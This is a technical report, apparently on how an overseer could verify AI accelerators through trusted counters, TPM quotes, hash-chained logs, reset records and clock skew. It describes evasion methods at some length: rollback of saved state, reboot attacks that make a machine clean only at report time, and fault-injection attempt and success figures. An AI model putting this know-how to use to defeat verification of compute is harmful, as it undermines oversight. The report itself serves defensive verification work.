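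*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) studies rollback in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that runs a small program, called an enclave, in isolation from the operating system. The paper's conference slides describe an enclave that manages a bank account with a balance of 300. The owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the enclave with the first saved balance and has 300 to spend again. If an accelerator kept its count of debug unlocks in ordinary storage, someone could hide an unlock in the same way, by restoring an earlier count.

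The basic defense against rollback is to increment a trusted counter whenever the data change and save the new value with the data. Intel's *Monotonic Counters* explains that restored data will contain an old value that no longer matches the counter. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) uses the same comparison for small connected devices and treats any mismatch as a rollback attempt.

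An accidental power cut can also cause a mismatch. If the device raises its counter from 7 to 8 and loses power before it saves the new data, the newest data in storage are still numbered 7. The device will reject them every time it restarts, because the counter can't go back and no data numbered 8 exist. If the device saves the data first instead, a power cut before the counter moves could leave two different versions with the same number.

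*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) solved this problem by replacing the count with a hash, kept in protected memory, that summarizes every request a program has received. After a crash, the host may resubmit the last request, but the program accepts it only if it fits the hash, so an attacker who causes a crash cannot substitute a different request. Repeating the request recovers the lost state because the program must be deterministic, meaning that the same requests always produce the same result.

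Levin and colleagues' device instead keeps its most recent statements, perhaps ten, in its own durable memory, and stores each one before it moves the counter. A host that loses a statement in a power failure can fetch it again. When the device starts, it deletes any stored statement whose number is higher than the counter, so a badly timed power cut cannot produce two statements with the same number. An accelerator with such a store could let an honest operator recover report 44.

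### The cost of durable memory

A counter must save every increment to memory that keeps its contents without power, and such memory is slow and wears out. Parno and colleagues used the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on many servers and PCs. The TPM specification required the chip to support only one counter increment every five seconds. The chip's general-purpose durable memory was good for about 100,000 writes, so writing once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. An optimized version of their system writes only twice each time the computer starts, and they estimated that the memory would last more than 136 years. That version needs a backup power supply because it cannot handle a sudden loss of power.

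SGX counters had similar limits. Matetic and colleagues found that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. At one increment every 250 milliseconds, the memory would last about three days. Reinstalling Intel's supporting software or removing the motherboard's battery deleted every counter.

These limits matter less for numbering reports than for busy databases. A counter limited to 100,000 writes would last about 274 years at one report a day, but only about 69 days at one report a minute. The fuses that enforce minimum firmware versions are too few to count reports at either rate.

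To avoid the slow local memory, Matetic and colleagues had machines store one another's counters. When an enclave restarts, it retrieves its latest value from the other machines. An update takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network, and a rollback requires resetting all the participating machines to their initial state. That would be difficult if the machines belonged to different companies, but in a data center one operator controls all of them. An overseer would therefore need at least one copy of each counter outside the operator's control.

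### Counters in commercial hardware

Intel has since dropped the SGX counter from much of its range. Intel's support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, last reviewed in August 2021, says that Intel removed the underlying services from every Linux platform, starting with version 2.9 of its development kit. The counter was still available on Windows 10. Intel also says that enclaves on server hardware lack the component that provided it. Some cloud companies use a TPM for counters instead.

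Cloud companies now mostly protect whole virtual machines, and Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-Store* that these have no local hardware counter. This affects GPU attestation because a customer's verifier may run inside such a machine. If it saves past reports on the server's own disk, the host could restore a copy of the disk from last month, and the verifier would lose every report saved since then.

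A product may also describe a counter as monotonic even though someone can set its value. Thales' *Monotonic Counter Objects* documents a hardware security module, a device that stores keys for banks and other companies. The module's counter rises by one at each reading, but its security officer can set it to another value, so an overseer should ask who holds that role.

Many newer PCs keep a counter in the flash chip that stores their start-up firmware. The TPM on these machines is often firmware inside the main processor, and its saved data is in the same flash chip. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine computers would detect an old copy of this data. Seven rejected the old copy and started with an empty TPM, so the user lost access to the keys it had held. The other two, AMD desktops whose flash chips had no such counter, accepted the old copy.

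The computers with counters were also vulnerable. Werling and colleagues found that they could use fault injection to extract the counter's secret key from one manufacturer's flash chips, and that AMD's controllers did not check whether an increment had succeeded. With physical access, they used each flaw to restore old TPM data on a laptop that had passed the simpler test. None of the companies they informed committed to fixing the underlying flaws. A counter in a separate flash chip can therefore stop an attacker who controls the host but fail against one with physical access to the board. An accelerator would be better protected if its counter were in the same package as the root of trust.

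Another flaw in flash chips from all three manufacturers in the study is that their counters return to zero when incremented past 4,294,967,295. The researchers needed four to six weeks of continuous increments to reach that limit. A report counter of the same size would take 136 years to reach it at one report a second, so normal use could not have caused a sudden drop to zero.

### Recent work on state continuity

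Researchers use the term "state continuity" for the general goal that a program should resume after an interruption from the state it was in before. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 moves the evidence to other machines.

Sommer and colleagues use an outside counter service whose update interval can range from 1 to 281 milliseconds. To save time, a program can group many changes under one counter update. A rollback can then erase only the changes made since the last update, which is at most one write if the program updates the counter at every write.

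Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) note that if someone crashes a program and restores an older version of its disk while it is off, the recovering program cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash. A system that only detects the rollback will refuse to run on the old data but may be unable to continue. Their system, *Rollbaccine*, copies disk writes to a second machine so that it can recover. In most of their tests, this slowed the system by no more than 19 percent.

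*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) describes how to recover the state from other copies without durable storage or a trusted counter. The method still works if any number of the copies roll back, as long as this does not happen too often. An operator who deliberately rolled back all of them at once would break that condition.

A state or a counter can also go back for legitimate reasons. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents secure and auditable rollback as something cloud applications need. Moving a running program to a new machine can also restart its count, because the hardware counter stays on the old machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) handles this by carrying the old value over as an offset. If the old counter stood at 500 and the new one has reached 3, the program reports 503. A verifier that received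 only the 3 would record a large decrease after a legitimate move.

### The fields of a TPM quote

The TPM is the closest thing to a working example on today's servers. Its signed report is called a quote. The developer tutorial *What Attestation is* (tpm.dev, 2021) lists what the signature covers: a hash of selected measurements, data from the requester such as a nonce, the TPM's firmware version, and four fields about its history. The definitions below come from Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)* and tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock(1)*. A "clear" is a command that wipes the TPM for a new owner.

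| Field | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clock | Milliseconds for which the TPM has had power since the last clear |
| Reset count | Number of TPM resets since the last clear |
| Restart count | Number of shutdown commands, or signals that begin a new measured launch, since the last reset or clear |
| Safe | "Yes" if the TPM has never reported a higher clock value than the current one |

According to tpm.dev, the reset count is an indirect sign of reboots, and the restart count is an indirect sign that the computer has gone to sleep and woken up.

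Suppose a verifier requests two quotes 24 hours apart. The reset count rises from 12 to 14, and the clock advances by 82,800,000 milliseconds, or 23 hours. The TPM has reset twice and, if its clock is accurate, spent about an hour without power. A reset count that falls from 14 to 0 probably means someone has cleared the TPM, which an honest company might do before reassigning a server.

The "safe" flag exists because the clock can go backwards. The TPM saves its clock during an orderly shutdown. After a sudden loss of power, it may have to resume from an older saved value, so it may already have reported a later time.

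The flag's value can be hard to explain in practice. In the mailing-list thread *tpm2_quote and "safe"* (Roberts and Oliver, 2018), Oliver described collecting quotes from several servers, for example every five minutes. Occasionally one quote had the flag set to 1 while the rest had 0, although as far as Oliver could tell, the servers had not rebooted, shut down or entered a power-saving state. Some Lenovo laptops always returned 1. Oliver had checked the signatures and the script that read the quotes, and wondered whether the processor was briefly cutting the TPM's power. Roberts, writing from Intel, thought the TPM itself might be at fault. A software simulator behaved correctly, and nobody in the thread identified a cause.

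By the definition above, 1 should mean "yes", the good answer, although Oliver regarded it as the odd value. On that definition, the laptops were probably normal and the servers' usual 0 needed an explanation. Under either reading, the flag changed back and forth without a known reboot, so a verifier cannot take a change as proof of a reboot.

All four fields describe the TPM, not the GPU. A GPU can reset while the server and its TPM keep running. Someone could move a GPU to another server, and both TPMs would still have ordinary histories. Rebooting the server raises the TPM's reset count, but the quote doesn't show whether the same GPU was present before and after. An overseer could use TPM quotes to check an operator's account of when a server was on, if other evidence links the TPM to the server and the server to its GPUs.

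### Chained logs and the verifier's memory

A counter can show that report 44 is missing but contains nothing about what was in it. A hash-chained log ties each report to all the earlier ones, so that the operator can't later substitute a different report 44. Each entry has a hash computed from the previous hash and the new report:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ reportₙ)

Suppose the chip signs the latest hash with every report. The verifier has h₄₃ and then receives report 45 along with h₄₅. It cannot compute h₄₅ without report 44, so it asks the operator for that report. If the operator supplies an altered copy, the computed hash will not match the one the chip signed.

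Levin and colleagues describe how PeerReview, an earlier system, used such logs to audit computers that don't trust one another. Each computer logs every message it sends or receives, and other computers act as witnesses by rerunning the logged work and checking that the results match. A trusted counter simplifies the audit. The witness sends a nonce and the number of the last entry it checked, and the computer has to return a signed statement of its current number and every entry in between. A signed log also protects the honest party, because a witness cannot invent an entry to accuse someone.

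The chain alone doesn't reveal whether the end of a log is missing. If the chip has reached entry 46 but the operator presents a log that ends at entry 43, all the hashes in that log are still correct. The verifier needs a current value signed with a fresh nonce to detect the omission. A chain can also split, with two different versions of entry 44 that both follow correctly from entry 43. A sound counter in the chip prevents this, but if the counter fails, only comparing copies held by different verifiers can reveal the split.

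These checks work only if the verifier stores the reports it receives. If a chip reports 45 in June and 30 in July, a verifier without the June report cannot detect the decrease. Storing one number and one hash per chip would be enough to catch it. But designers often prefer verifiers that store nothing between requests, because they are easier to run on several machines at once. The tpm.dev tutorial recommends this approach, but acknowledges that a server has to store earlier reset counts to use them to detect reboots.

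The verifier's own database can be rolled back too. If a technician restores a week-old backup, the database loses the latest reports, and every chip will seem to have skipped several numbers. An overseer should therefore keep copies in more than one place. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes a system that spreads the record among the clients of a service. Each client can detect when a set number of others, typically a majority, have acknowledged its request. Two governments that each kept the latest hashes for the same chips could compare them in a similar way.

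### When no report arrives

NVIDIA's reports are not numbered, so a verifier can find a gap only by comparing the reports it received with its own schedule. Fleet Intelligence checks daily, so one missed check leaves about two days between signed reports. An operator could also remove a GPU from its server and return it between two checks without causing a gap.

A gap shows that the verifier received no acceptable report in that period, but not whether the chip was off, idle or working. A host-level attacker can create a gap at will, but a failed network switch or a fault at the verifier can also cause one. The tpm.dev tutorial suggests frequent attestation as a way to detect the theft of a running machine. Reporting every five minutes would expose a theft sooner than reporting daily, but brief network faults would then cause many more gaps.

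A gap in the reports can also mean that a protection has worked. Chu and colleagues write that detecting a rollback turns the attack into a denial of service. A chip that won't start from old data sends no reports, and one that starts afresh may have a new identity that the verifier doesn't recognize.

The next report can narrow down the possibilities if the chip has suitable counters. Suppose a chip is silent for seven days (168 hours) and the operator blames a power cut. The chip then reports again, with signed counts of its boots, its reports and its hours with power:

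| Change since the last report | What the verifier can infer |
|---|---|
| One boot, 2 hours with power | The chip was off for nearly all of the week, as the operator said |
| No boots, 168 hours with power | The chip was on throughout, so there was no power cut |
| Five boots, 60 hours with power | The chip ran for part of the week, and the operator has to explain the restarts |
| Report number up by 40 | The chip signed 39 reports that the verifier never received |

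If the operator had blamed the network instead, 168 hours with power would be consistent with that explanation, but the verifier still wouldn't know what the chip had computed. A jump of 40 in the report number would be harder to explain by a network fault, because the verifier's nonces could not have reached the chip. Someone on site must have requested those reports, perhaps for an innocent local check.

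An honest operator can prepare for outages by having the chip continue to sign numbered reports on a schedule and submitting them once the connection returns. These reports would lack the verifier's nonces, so their exact times would be uncertain. But the hash chain would fix their order, and the last report before the outage and the first one after it would limit when the chip could have made them.

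Other records can support the operator's explanation of a gap. If a network fault disconnected a whole building, every chip in it should have stopped reporting at about the same time, and the network company should have a record of the fault. If only one GPU in a server of eight stops reporting, the cause is more likely to be specific to that GPU. Before planned maintenance, the operator can give notice of the dates and the chips involved.

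The overseer should also set a limit in advance on how long a chip may stop reporting without an explanation. If a chip exceeds the limit, an inspector could examine it before the overseer accepts its reports again. If the chip never resumes reporting, there will be no later counter values to check, so the overseer will need to see the chip itself or the manufacturer's record of receiving it.

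## Resets and crashes

When an accelerator restarts, it loses most of the evidence of what it was doing before. Most restarts have ordinary causes, such as a driver update, a software crash or a new customer taking over the machine. But an operator can also restart a chip just before each report to put it into a clean state. And someone who attacks a chip by fault injection usually crashes it many times before succeeding, so an unusual number of restarts may be a sign of such an attack.

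### Machines that are clean only at report time

Suppose an overseer requests a report from a GPU at noon every day. The operator runs altered firmware for most of the day, restarts the GPU with genuine firmware at 11:50, and switches back after the report. Every report has a valid signature, a fresh nonce and the right hashes. *On reporting of the time of attestation measurements* (Kruus and Challener, 2015) calls this a reboot attack, in which someone puts the machine in a correct state only when an attestation is about to take place. The attack works because a fresh nonce shows that the report was signed recently, but doesn't show when the measurements were taken.

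Irregular request times make the attack harder, but the host receives each request first and could delay it while the chip restarts. So the verifier needs evidence of how long the chip has been in the state it reports.

Kruus and Challener's remedy, "provably dated measurements", ties each measurement to a counter of elapsed time in the server's TPM. Challener and Kruus (2011), in *System and Method for Measuring Staleness of Attestation Measurements*, an earlier patent application, set out the steps:

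1. Each time the TPM powers up, it sets a tick counter to zero and draws a 20-byte random number, which it keeps until the power goes off.
2. During start-up, software obtains a signed statement of the tick count and the random number. It adds a hash of this statement to one of the TPM's measurement registers. The register is a hash chain, which fixes the order of its entries.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs the register's value and a new statement of the tick count. The host supplies a log of the register's entries.
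4. The verifier recomputes the register from the log, checks that both statements contain the same random number, and subtracts:

age of the start-up entry = ticks now − ticks at start-up

Suppose the counter ticks once a second and stood at 40 in the start-up entry and 640 in the noon report. The entry is 600 seconds old, so the machine started at about 11:50. If every daily report looks like this, the reports cover only ten minutes of each day, or 0.7 percent of the time. If the verifier sent its request 900 seconds before the answer, the machine must have restarted after the request.

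Software can add further time marks as the machine runs. Challener and Kruus compare these marks to layers of rock, where a fossil must be younger than the layer below it and older than the layer above. If a program's hash lies between marks made at ticks 100 and 300, the machine measured that program between those two times.

The main drawback is extra work for the verifier. A register that contains a time mark has a different value after every start, so the verifier can't compare it with a fixed reference value and has to work through the log. Challener and Kruus therefore suggest putting the marks in a register that nothing else uses. The operating system can then add them without changes to the server's BIOS, although the verifier must also check the operating system's measurement.

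### Restarts between two good reports

In a variant Challener and Kruus call "reboot in the middle", a machine gives a good report at 9:00, runs altered software during the day, and restarts into its good state before the next report at 17:00. The verifier can detect the restart because the random number differs between the two reports. Forging a record of the session in between wouldn't help the operator, since the verifier compares only the two good sessions.

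A changed random number shows at least one restart, and the TPM's reset count gives the exact number. An attacker who starts altered firmware and then returns to the original needs two restarts, but one who takes over running software needs only one to remove the traces. A single unexplained restart is therefore not much more reassuring than two.

None of this shows what the machine did before it restarted, and a company that restarts its servers every night at 11:50 may have chosen that time for maintenance. The pattern is much harder to explain if the requests come at random times. If a chip restarts once a day for reasons unconnected with the requests, the chance that a given request arrives within 15 minutes after a restart is about 1 percent, and the chance that three in a row do is roughly one in 900,000.

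These records cover the server, not the GPU. A GPU's root of trust would need a tick counter and either a random number or a reset count to show when the GPU restarted.

The CHIPS Alliance specification for Caliptra defines a reboot counter for each component of the chip that contains it. The counter includes partial resets, which leave the rest of the chip running. In the specification's example, a component starts with firmware A, resets once, changes to firmware B and then resets twice more. The counter then reads 4, and the cumulative hash covers the sequence A, A, B, B, B. The operator's log needs only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2, because the verifier can work out the repeats from the counter.

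However, like the cumulative hash, the counter resets at every cold boot, so a chip that loses power shortly before each report always starts a new record. An overseer would need to combine the counter with a signed uptime or a count of cold boots that survives power loss.

A device could also record its state between requests. The IETF's *TUDA* (2022), a draft standard for time-based attestation, replaces the verifier's nonce with time stamps from a trusted source. A device can then keep an audit log of its past and current states without waiting for a request. An operator who ran altered firmware between two requests would have to explain the missing entries.

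### Why fault injection crashes chips

Attackers use fault injection to make a chip err at a chosen moment, such as when it compares a firmware key with the approved one. A chip works correctly only within limits on its supply voltage, clock, temperature and surrounding electromagnetic fields. Signals have a fixed time in each clock cycle to pass through the circuits. If the voltage dips, the circuits slow down, and a signal that arrives late can leave a wrong value in a storage cell. A clock pulse that comes too early can do the same.

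A small disturbance usually has no effect because designers leave some margin. A large one corrupts many values at once and crashes the chip. For an attack to succeed, the disturbance must fall in the narrow range between them, where the chip makes a few errors and keeps running, and an error must affect the right instruction. *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025), by the security company IOActive, plots results in which a sharp boundary separates disturbances that had no effect from those that crashed the chip. The successful attacks lie along that boundary, and only at the moments when the chip was executing the instruction that mattered.

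The attacker can't see in advance where the boundary lies, so most attempts fail.

### How many attempts it takes

The best figures for server hardware come from *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021). The researchers attacked the security processor in three generations of AMD server chips by disturbing its supply voltage. They targeted the boot ROM's check of a public key, so that the processor would accept firmware signed with their own key. They reset the chip after every failed attempt.

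| AMD generation | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Failures, each followed by a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | 110,382 | 144 | 0.130% | 110,238 |
| Zen 2 | 15,459 | 17 | 0.110% | 15,442 |
| Zen 3 | 486,695 | 170 | 0.035% | 486,525 |

These totals include the search for a disturbance that worked. Once the researchers had narrowed the search, the success rates rose to between 0.129 and 0.197 percent, or one success in about 500 to 800 attempts. They could make about 1,100 attempts an hour, and the average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

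More recent figures come from the RP2350, a processor for electronics projects and embedded devices that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. It is far simpler than a GPU, but it has sensors for detecting fault injection, and outsiders have tested them with unusual openness. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes a contest to extract a secret from the chip. Nobody claimed the $10,000 prize in the first month, so the company extended the deadline and doubled the amount. It then received four valid entries and paid each in full. A security team hired by Raspberry Pi found a fifth attack.

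Four of the five attacks used faults, and the other read the chip's one-time-programmable memory with an ion beam. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), written by the people behind the attacks, reports that they could reopen disabled debug ports and run unverified firmware. According to Muench and colleagues' conference slides, later revisions of the chip fix four of the five.

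IOActive measured how much the sensors help by running a simple counting loop on the chip and trying to change its result without triggering a sensor. With the sensors effectively off, the best success rate was almost 14 percent. At the highest sensitivity, it fell to about one in 625,000. The researchers could make 30 attempts a second, so a success still took less than six hours on average. They had ideal conditions, including a program that constantly repeated the vulnerable instruction. They estimate that a real attack with the same technique might take several months, though the contest winners found easier methods.

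### Sensors and reset records

A brownout detector resets the chip when the supply voltage is too low for reliable operation. It protects mainly against weak or failing power supplies, and a very short dip may end before it responds.

Glitch sensors monitor a chip for brief disturbances. Each of the RP2350's four sensors contains a pair of storage cells that should always hold the same value. A disturbance that flips only one of them triggers the sensor. If it flips both, a delay in the circuit makes their values differ one clock cycle later. The chip can then reset itself.

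A reset-cause register records why the chip last restarted. Embassy's *Struct ChipReset*, documentation from an open-source software project, lists separate flags on the RP2350 for power-on, brownout, the reset pin, requests from a debugger, power-supply glitches and timeouts of the watchdog, a timer that restarts a chip whose software has stopped responding. The older RP2040 has a single flag for both power-on and brownout, according to Embassy's *Struct ChipReset* for that chip, so a reader can't distinguish a dip in the power supply from someone switching the device on. Microchip's *29.2 Features* lists a separate reset source for a processor that has locked up.

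A failed fault injection could appear as a brownout, a lockup, a watchdog timeout or a glitch, or it could look ordinary. Buhren and Krachenfels restarted the AMD chip from outside after each failure, and a reset-cause register would probably have recorded each restart as an external reset.

| Feature | What it senses or records | Does the record survive a loss of power? | Does it reach a signed report? |
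|---|---|---|---|
| Brownout detector | Low supply voltage | Only if something else stores it | Only if firmware adds it |
| Glitch sensor | Brief disturbances near the sensor | Probably not on the RP2350 | Only if firmware adds it |
| Reset-cause register | The reason for the last reset | No: power-on becomes the new reason | Only if firmware adds it |
| Caliptra's reboot counters | Resets and updates of each component | No: they return to zero | Yes, on request |

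A reset-cause register is weak evidence on its own because it describes only one reset, and anyone who can switch the server off and on can change the recorded cause from "glitch" to "power-on". According to Embassy's *Module regs*, the RP2350 also keeps a cumulative record of which sensors have fired, but not of how often they fired.

According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's boot ROM hashes the life stage, debug status, version numbers, keys and first firmware into its first two measurement registers, but not a reset cause or a glitch flag. NVIDIA's attestation claims don't include anything similar either. Buhren and Krachenfels mention an NVIDIA patent for a glitch detector in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another. They consider it promising but warn that some disturbances might still escape a given detector. The patent does not establish that any NVIDIA GPU contains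 the circuit.

The RP2350 results support that warning. The hired team found that the sensors missed enough voltage glitches to make attacks feasible, and that electromagnetic pulses could cause errors in a small area without disturbing the sensors elsewhere. Raspberry Pi has since lowered its estimate of the sensors' effectiveness. It also found that attackers could inject several precisely timed faults more easily than it had assumed.

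The more sensitive an accelerator's sensors are, the more often ordinary electrical noise will trigger them. Each time this resets the chip, it can interrupt a training run on thousands of GPUs. A manufacturer would be tempted to choose a lower sensitivity, but the RP2350's sensors detected nothing at their two lowest levels. It would be better for the chip to count triggers without always resetting, and IOActive notes that the RP2350's sensors can do this. An overseer who received a signed count could then investigate a sudden rise while the training run continued.

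### Expected resets

If an attacker makes N attempts and a share c of them end in a reset, the expected number of extra resets is N × c. With a success rate of p, the attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts to succeed once.

The example below assumes that 60 percent of attempts end in a reset and that a healthy GPU resets twice a month. Both figures are invented for the calculation; the section on false alarms covers real failure rates. The success rates come from the published tests on other chips.

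| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts | Expected extra resets |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (RP2350, sensors off) | 7 | 4 |
| 0.129% (AMD Zen 3, after the search) | 775 | 465 |
| 0.00016% (RP2350, highest sensitivity) | 625,000 | 375,000 |

A verifier with a reliable count would almost certainly notice 465 resets on a GPU that normally has two a month. Four extra resets, for a total of six, would be much less conspicuous. If resets occur independently at an average of two a month, about 1.7 percent of healthy GPUs will have six or more in a given month, or about 17 in a fleet of 1,000. Glitch sensors help even when they don't stop an attack, because they force the attacker to make more attempts, and the additional resets are easier to detect.

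The share of attempts that end in a reset depends on the target. In the AMD attack it was close to 100 percent, because the processor rejected the false key and stopped whenever the disturbance had no effect. The share could be far lower in an attack on a running program, which keeps running if the disturbance has no effect.

An attacker may also succeed early by luck. At a success rate of 0.129 percent, the chance of succeeding within 50 attempts is roughly 6 percent, though Buhren and Krachenfels found that their successes were not spread evenly over time. Even 50 attempts would cause about 30 resets under the same assumptions.

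If the reset counter is kept in non-volatile memory rated for 100,000 writes, that memory would wear out long before the 375,000th reset. A designer could make the chip stop after a set number of failed starts, much as OpenTitan limits attempts to change its life cycle state. But then a faulty power supply, or anyone able to interrupt start-up repeatedly, could disable an expensive accelerator.

A more serious problem is that an attacker who has compromised the root of trust can falsify the reset count, as well as hashes and debug flags. In the AMD attack, a customer's attestation checks still succeeded although the processor was running altered firmware. Evidence of failed attempts must therefore reach the verifier, or some component the attacker doesn't control, before the first successful attempt. A report every five minutes might achieve this against an attack that takes 45 minutes, but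 a daily report probably would not.

### Attacks that leave no count

A counter can miss failed attempts if the attack happens before the counter advances. On AMD's processors, the boot ROM checks the key before any firmware loads, so a counter in firmware would have recorded none of the failures. The hardware would have to record each reset before the boot ROM made any security decision.

Without such hardware, some evidence may remain outside the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that repeated attempts make a server take longer to start. A server that normally starts within ten minutes but takes an hour is worth investigating, although a failing component or a long firmware update could also cause the delay. The operator can hide the delay from an overseer who relies on the host's logs, but would find it harder to hide missed reports or an independent record of the building's power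 use.

An attack can also happen while the chip is out of contact. If the chip has a durable reset counter and the attack fails, the next report will show the higher count. If the attack succeeds, the count may be false, and the overseer may have only the gap in the reports and an inspector's findings. For their attack, Buhren and Krachenfels had to attach wires to the motherboard. Muench and colleagues note in their *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) that two of the RP2350 attacks need irreversible changes to the chip that may destroy it. An inspector might find such damage, but an attacker who already has a copy of the key could discard the board.

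A chip may be out of contact longest before it enters service. CHIPS Alliance warns that an adversary in the supply chain has essentially unlimited time to attack a chip, and could extract its secrets and silently impersonate it later. Caliptra partly addresses this by letting the new owner add random bits to the chip's fuses on arrival. The chip then derives a new identity, which someone who copied only the factory secret cannot reproduce.

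The owner has to make sure that the new identity comes from the chip, because a thief with the factory secret could register a false one. The remedy also fails if someone later reads the fuses, for instance during a repair. It protects an owner from a dishonest supplier, but an overseer who doesn't trust the owner would have to attend the registration or appoint someone to attend. If the chip had a durable reset counter, the overseer could also compare it with the manufacturer's figure at shipment and ask for an explanation if, for example, a new GPU arrived with 40,000 resets.

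An attacker can also practice on chips that the overseer has never enrolled. The failed attempts during the search for a working attack would then happen on those chips. If what the attacker learned carries over, an enrolled chip would show only the later failures. In AMD's case, the attacker may not need to touch the target, because Buhren and Krachenfels extracted keys that could sign false reports for a remote machine.

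An overseer can block this direct use of a stolen key by accepting reports only from enrolled chips, but this doesn't protect against what the attacker has learned. The most useful trace of that is probably in the manufacturer's sales records, which could reveal that a company bought 1,010 accelerators and enrolled 1,000. The other ten may be spares in a storeroom, where an inspector can count them.

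## Clocks that run wrong

If an accelerator does not count its resets, an overseer may still be able to detect a loss of power if the accelerator's clock falls behind while the power is off, as a TPM's does. NVIDIA's claims include no clock reading, so this method would work only with an accelerator that signs one, or with another part of the server that has a clock, such as the TPM.

A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and the true time. Its skew is the rate at which it gains or loses time, usually in parts per million (ppm), which is the same as microseconds per second. Its drift is the rate at which the skew changes. If C(t) is the clock's reading at true time t:

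offset = C(t) − t, skew = the rate of change of the offset, drift = the rate of change of the skew

Suppose a clock is 3 seconds ahead at noon on Monday and 5 seconds ahead at noon on Tuesday. It has gained 2 seconds in a day, so its skew is about 23 ppm. If it gains 2.5 seconds by Wednesday noon, its skew has risen to about 29 ppm, and the rise is drift. (Many papers use "drift" loosely to mean skew.)

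A verifier also has to know what the clock counts. A time-of-day clock gives the date and hour, and needs a battery or an outside source to stay right through a power cut. A powered-on clock, such as the TPM's, counts only while it has power. If a device has both and both are accurate, the difference between their elapsed times is how long the device was off. The toolkit in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* offers two clocks that count even less time, one that starts at the last restart and one that counts only while a particular protected program is running.

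### Crystals and parts per million

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal. The angle of the crystal's cut affects its frequency and how that frequency changes with temperature. According to IEEE's *Quartz Crystals*, the usual cut keeps the frequency nearly constant between about 0 and 70 °C. The trade site article *Quartz Crystals & Quartz Crystal Resonator Tutorial* gives typical figures of ±30 ppm between 0 and 60 °C, plus ±5 ppm a year as the crystal ages. Even when new, a standard oscillator may be wrong by 10 to 50 ppm, according to Wevolver's *Crystal oscillator fundamentals models and design guidelines*. Oscillators that keep their crystal in a small oven can be stable to 0.01 ppm.

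A day has 86,400 seconds, so an error of 20 ppm comes to 86,400 × 0.00002, or about 1.7 seconds a day.

| Cause | Error in ppm | Seconds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Instability of an oven-controlled oscillator | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| One year of ageing | 5 | 0.43 |
| A typical crystal error | 20 | 1.7 |
| The upper end of the usual range | 50 | 4.3 |
| A hidden ten-minute power-off | 6,944 | 600 |

A working crystal could not cause the error in the last row, but an ordinary power cut is not the only innocent explanation. The counter may stop in a low-power mode, or the device may resume from an old saved value after a sudden loss of power, as a TPM sometimes does.

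### What two signed timestamps can prove

The verifier does not know exactly when the chip read its clock. If the report contains the verifier's nonce, and the chip reads its clock only after receiving the nonce, the reading must fall between the moment the verifier sent the request and the moment it received the answer. Suppose the verifier sends two requests at times s₁ and s₂ and receives the answers at r₁ and r₂. The true time between the two readings is then:

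at least s₂ − r₁, and at most r₂ − s₁

If each exchange takes 0.1 seconds, the verifier can measure the elapsed time to within 0.1 seconds, however far apart the two requests are. The uncertainty in the skew therefore shrinks as the interval grows.

| Interval between reports | Uncertainty in skew from network delay | Error from a 50 ppm skew |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10,000 ppm | 0.0005 seconds |
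| 10 minutes | 167 ppm | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 hour | 28 ppm | 0.18 seconds |
| 1 day | 1.2 ppm | 4.3 seconds |
| 1 week | 0.17 ppm | 30 seconds |

The last column shows the drawback of long intervals. If the verifier knows only that a crystal is accurate to within 50 ppm, a two-second outage could pass unnoticed in a daily check. It is better to use long intervals to learn each chip's skew and shorter ones to look for outages. Once the verifier knows the skew to within 1 ppm, it should be able to predict the clock to within 0.004 seconds over an hour. Network delay then becomes the main limit on accuracy, and a two-second outage would be obvious.

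Waiting helps much more than sending many requests in quick succession when measuring clock skew. *On Reliability of Clock-skew-based Remote Computer Identification* (Polčák and Franková, 2014) gives the example of 70 packets sent over a fast connection in 861 microseconds. A clock with a skew of 100 ppm would gain only 86 nanoseconds in that time, far less than one tick of a typical computer's clock. Polčák and Franková also thinned a recording of more than five hours into seven samples, ranging from one packet per second to one per minute. Estimates from the denser samples came within 1 ppm of the final value after about two minutes, while the sparser samples took four to six minutes.

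This is far more precise than the table allows because the method combines many timestamps and assumes that the shortest network delay stays about the same. That assumption is reasonable on an ordinary network, but a hostile host can change the delay at any time. The bounds in the table still hold in that case, but a longer delay widens them. To make a ten-minute outage fit within the bounds, the host would have to add about ten minutes of delay to the two exchanges. A verifier could rule this out by rejecting any answer that takes longer than, say, one second.

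A location check measures how far away a chip could be by timing one exchange on the verifier's own clock. An answer within 1 millisecond, for example, puts the chip at most 150 kilometers away. Even a large skew in the chip's clock would not affect the result. A good result also would not show whether the chip had been off the night before.

### Skew as a fingerprint

If each crystal has its own skew, a verifier might recognize a device by it. Kohno, Broido and Claffy (2005), in *Remote Physical Device Fingerprinting*, tested this with timestamps that computers already include in ordinary internet traffic. They plotted the difference between each timestamp and the time on their own clock, then estimated the skew as the slope of a straight line fitted just above the points. The line lies above them because network delay can only make a timestamp look older.

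The main test covered 69 apparently identical PCs in a university laboratory for 38 days. Their measured clock skews ranged from −5.94 to 49.28 ppm, while each PC's highest and lowest daily estimates differed by an average of only 0.71 ppm. Some of the PCs were easy to tell apart by their skews, but not all.

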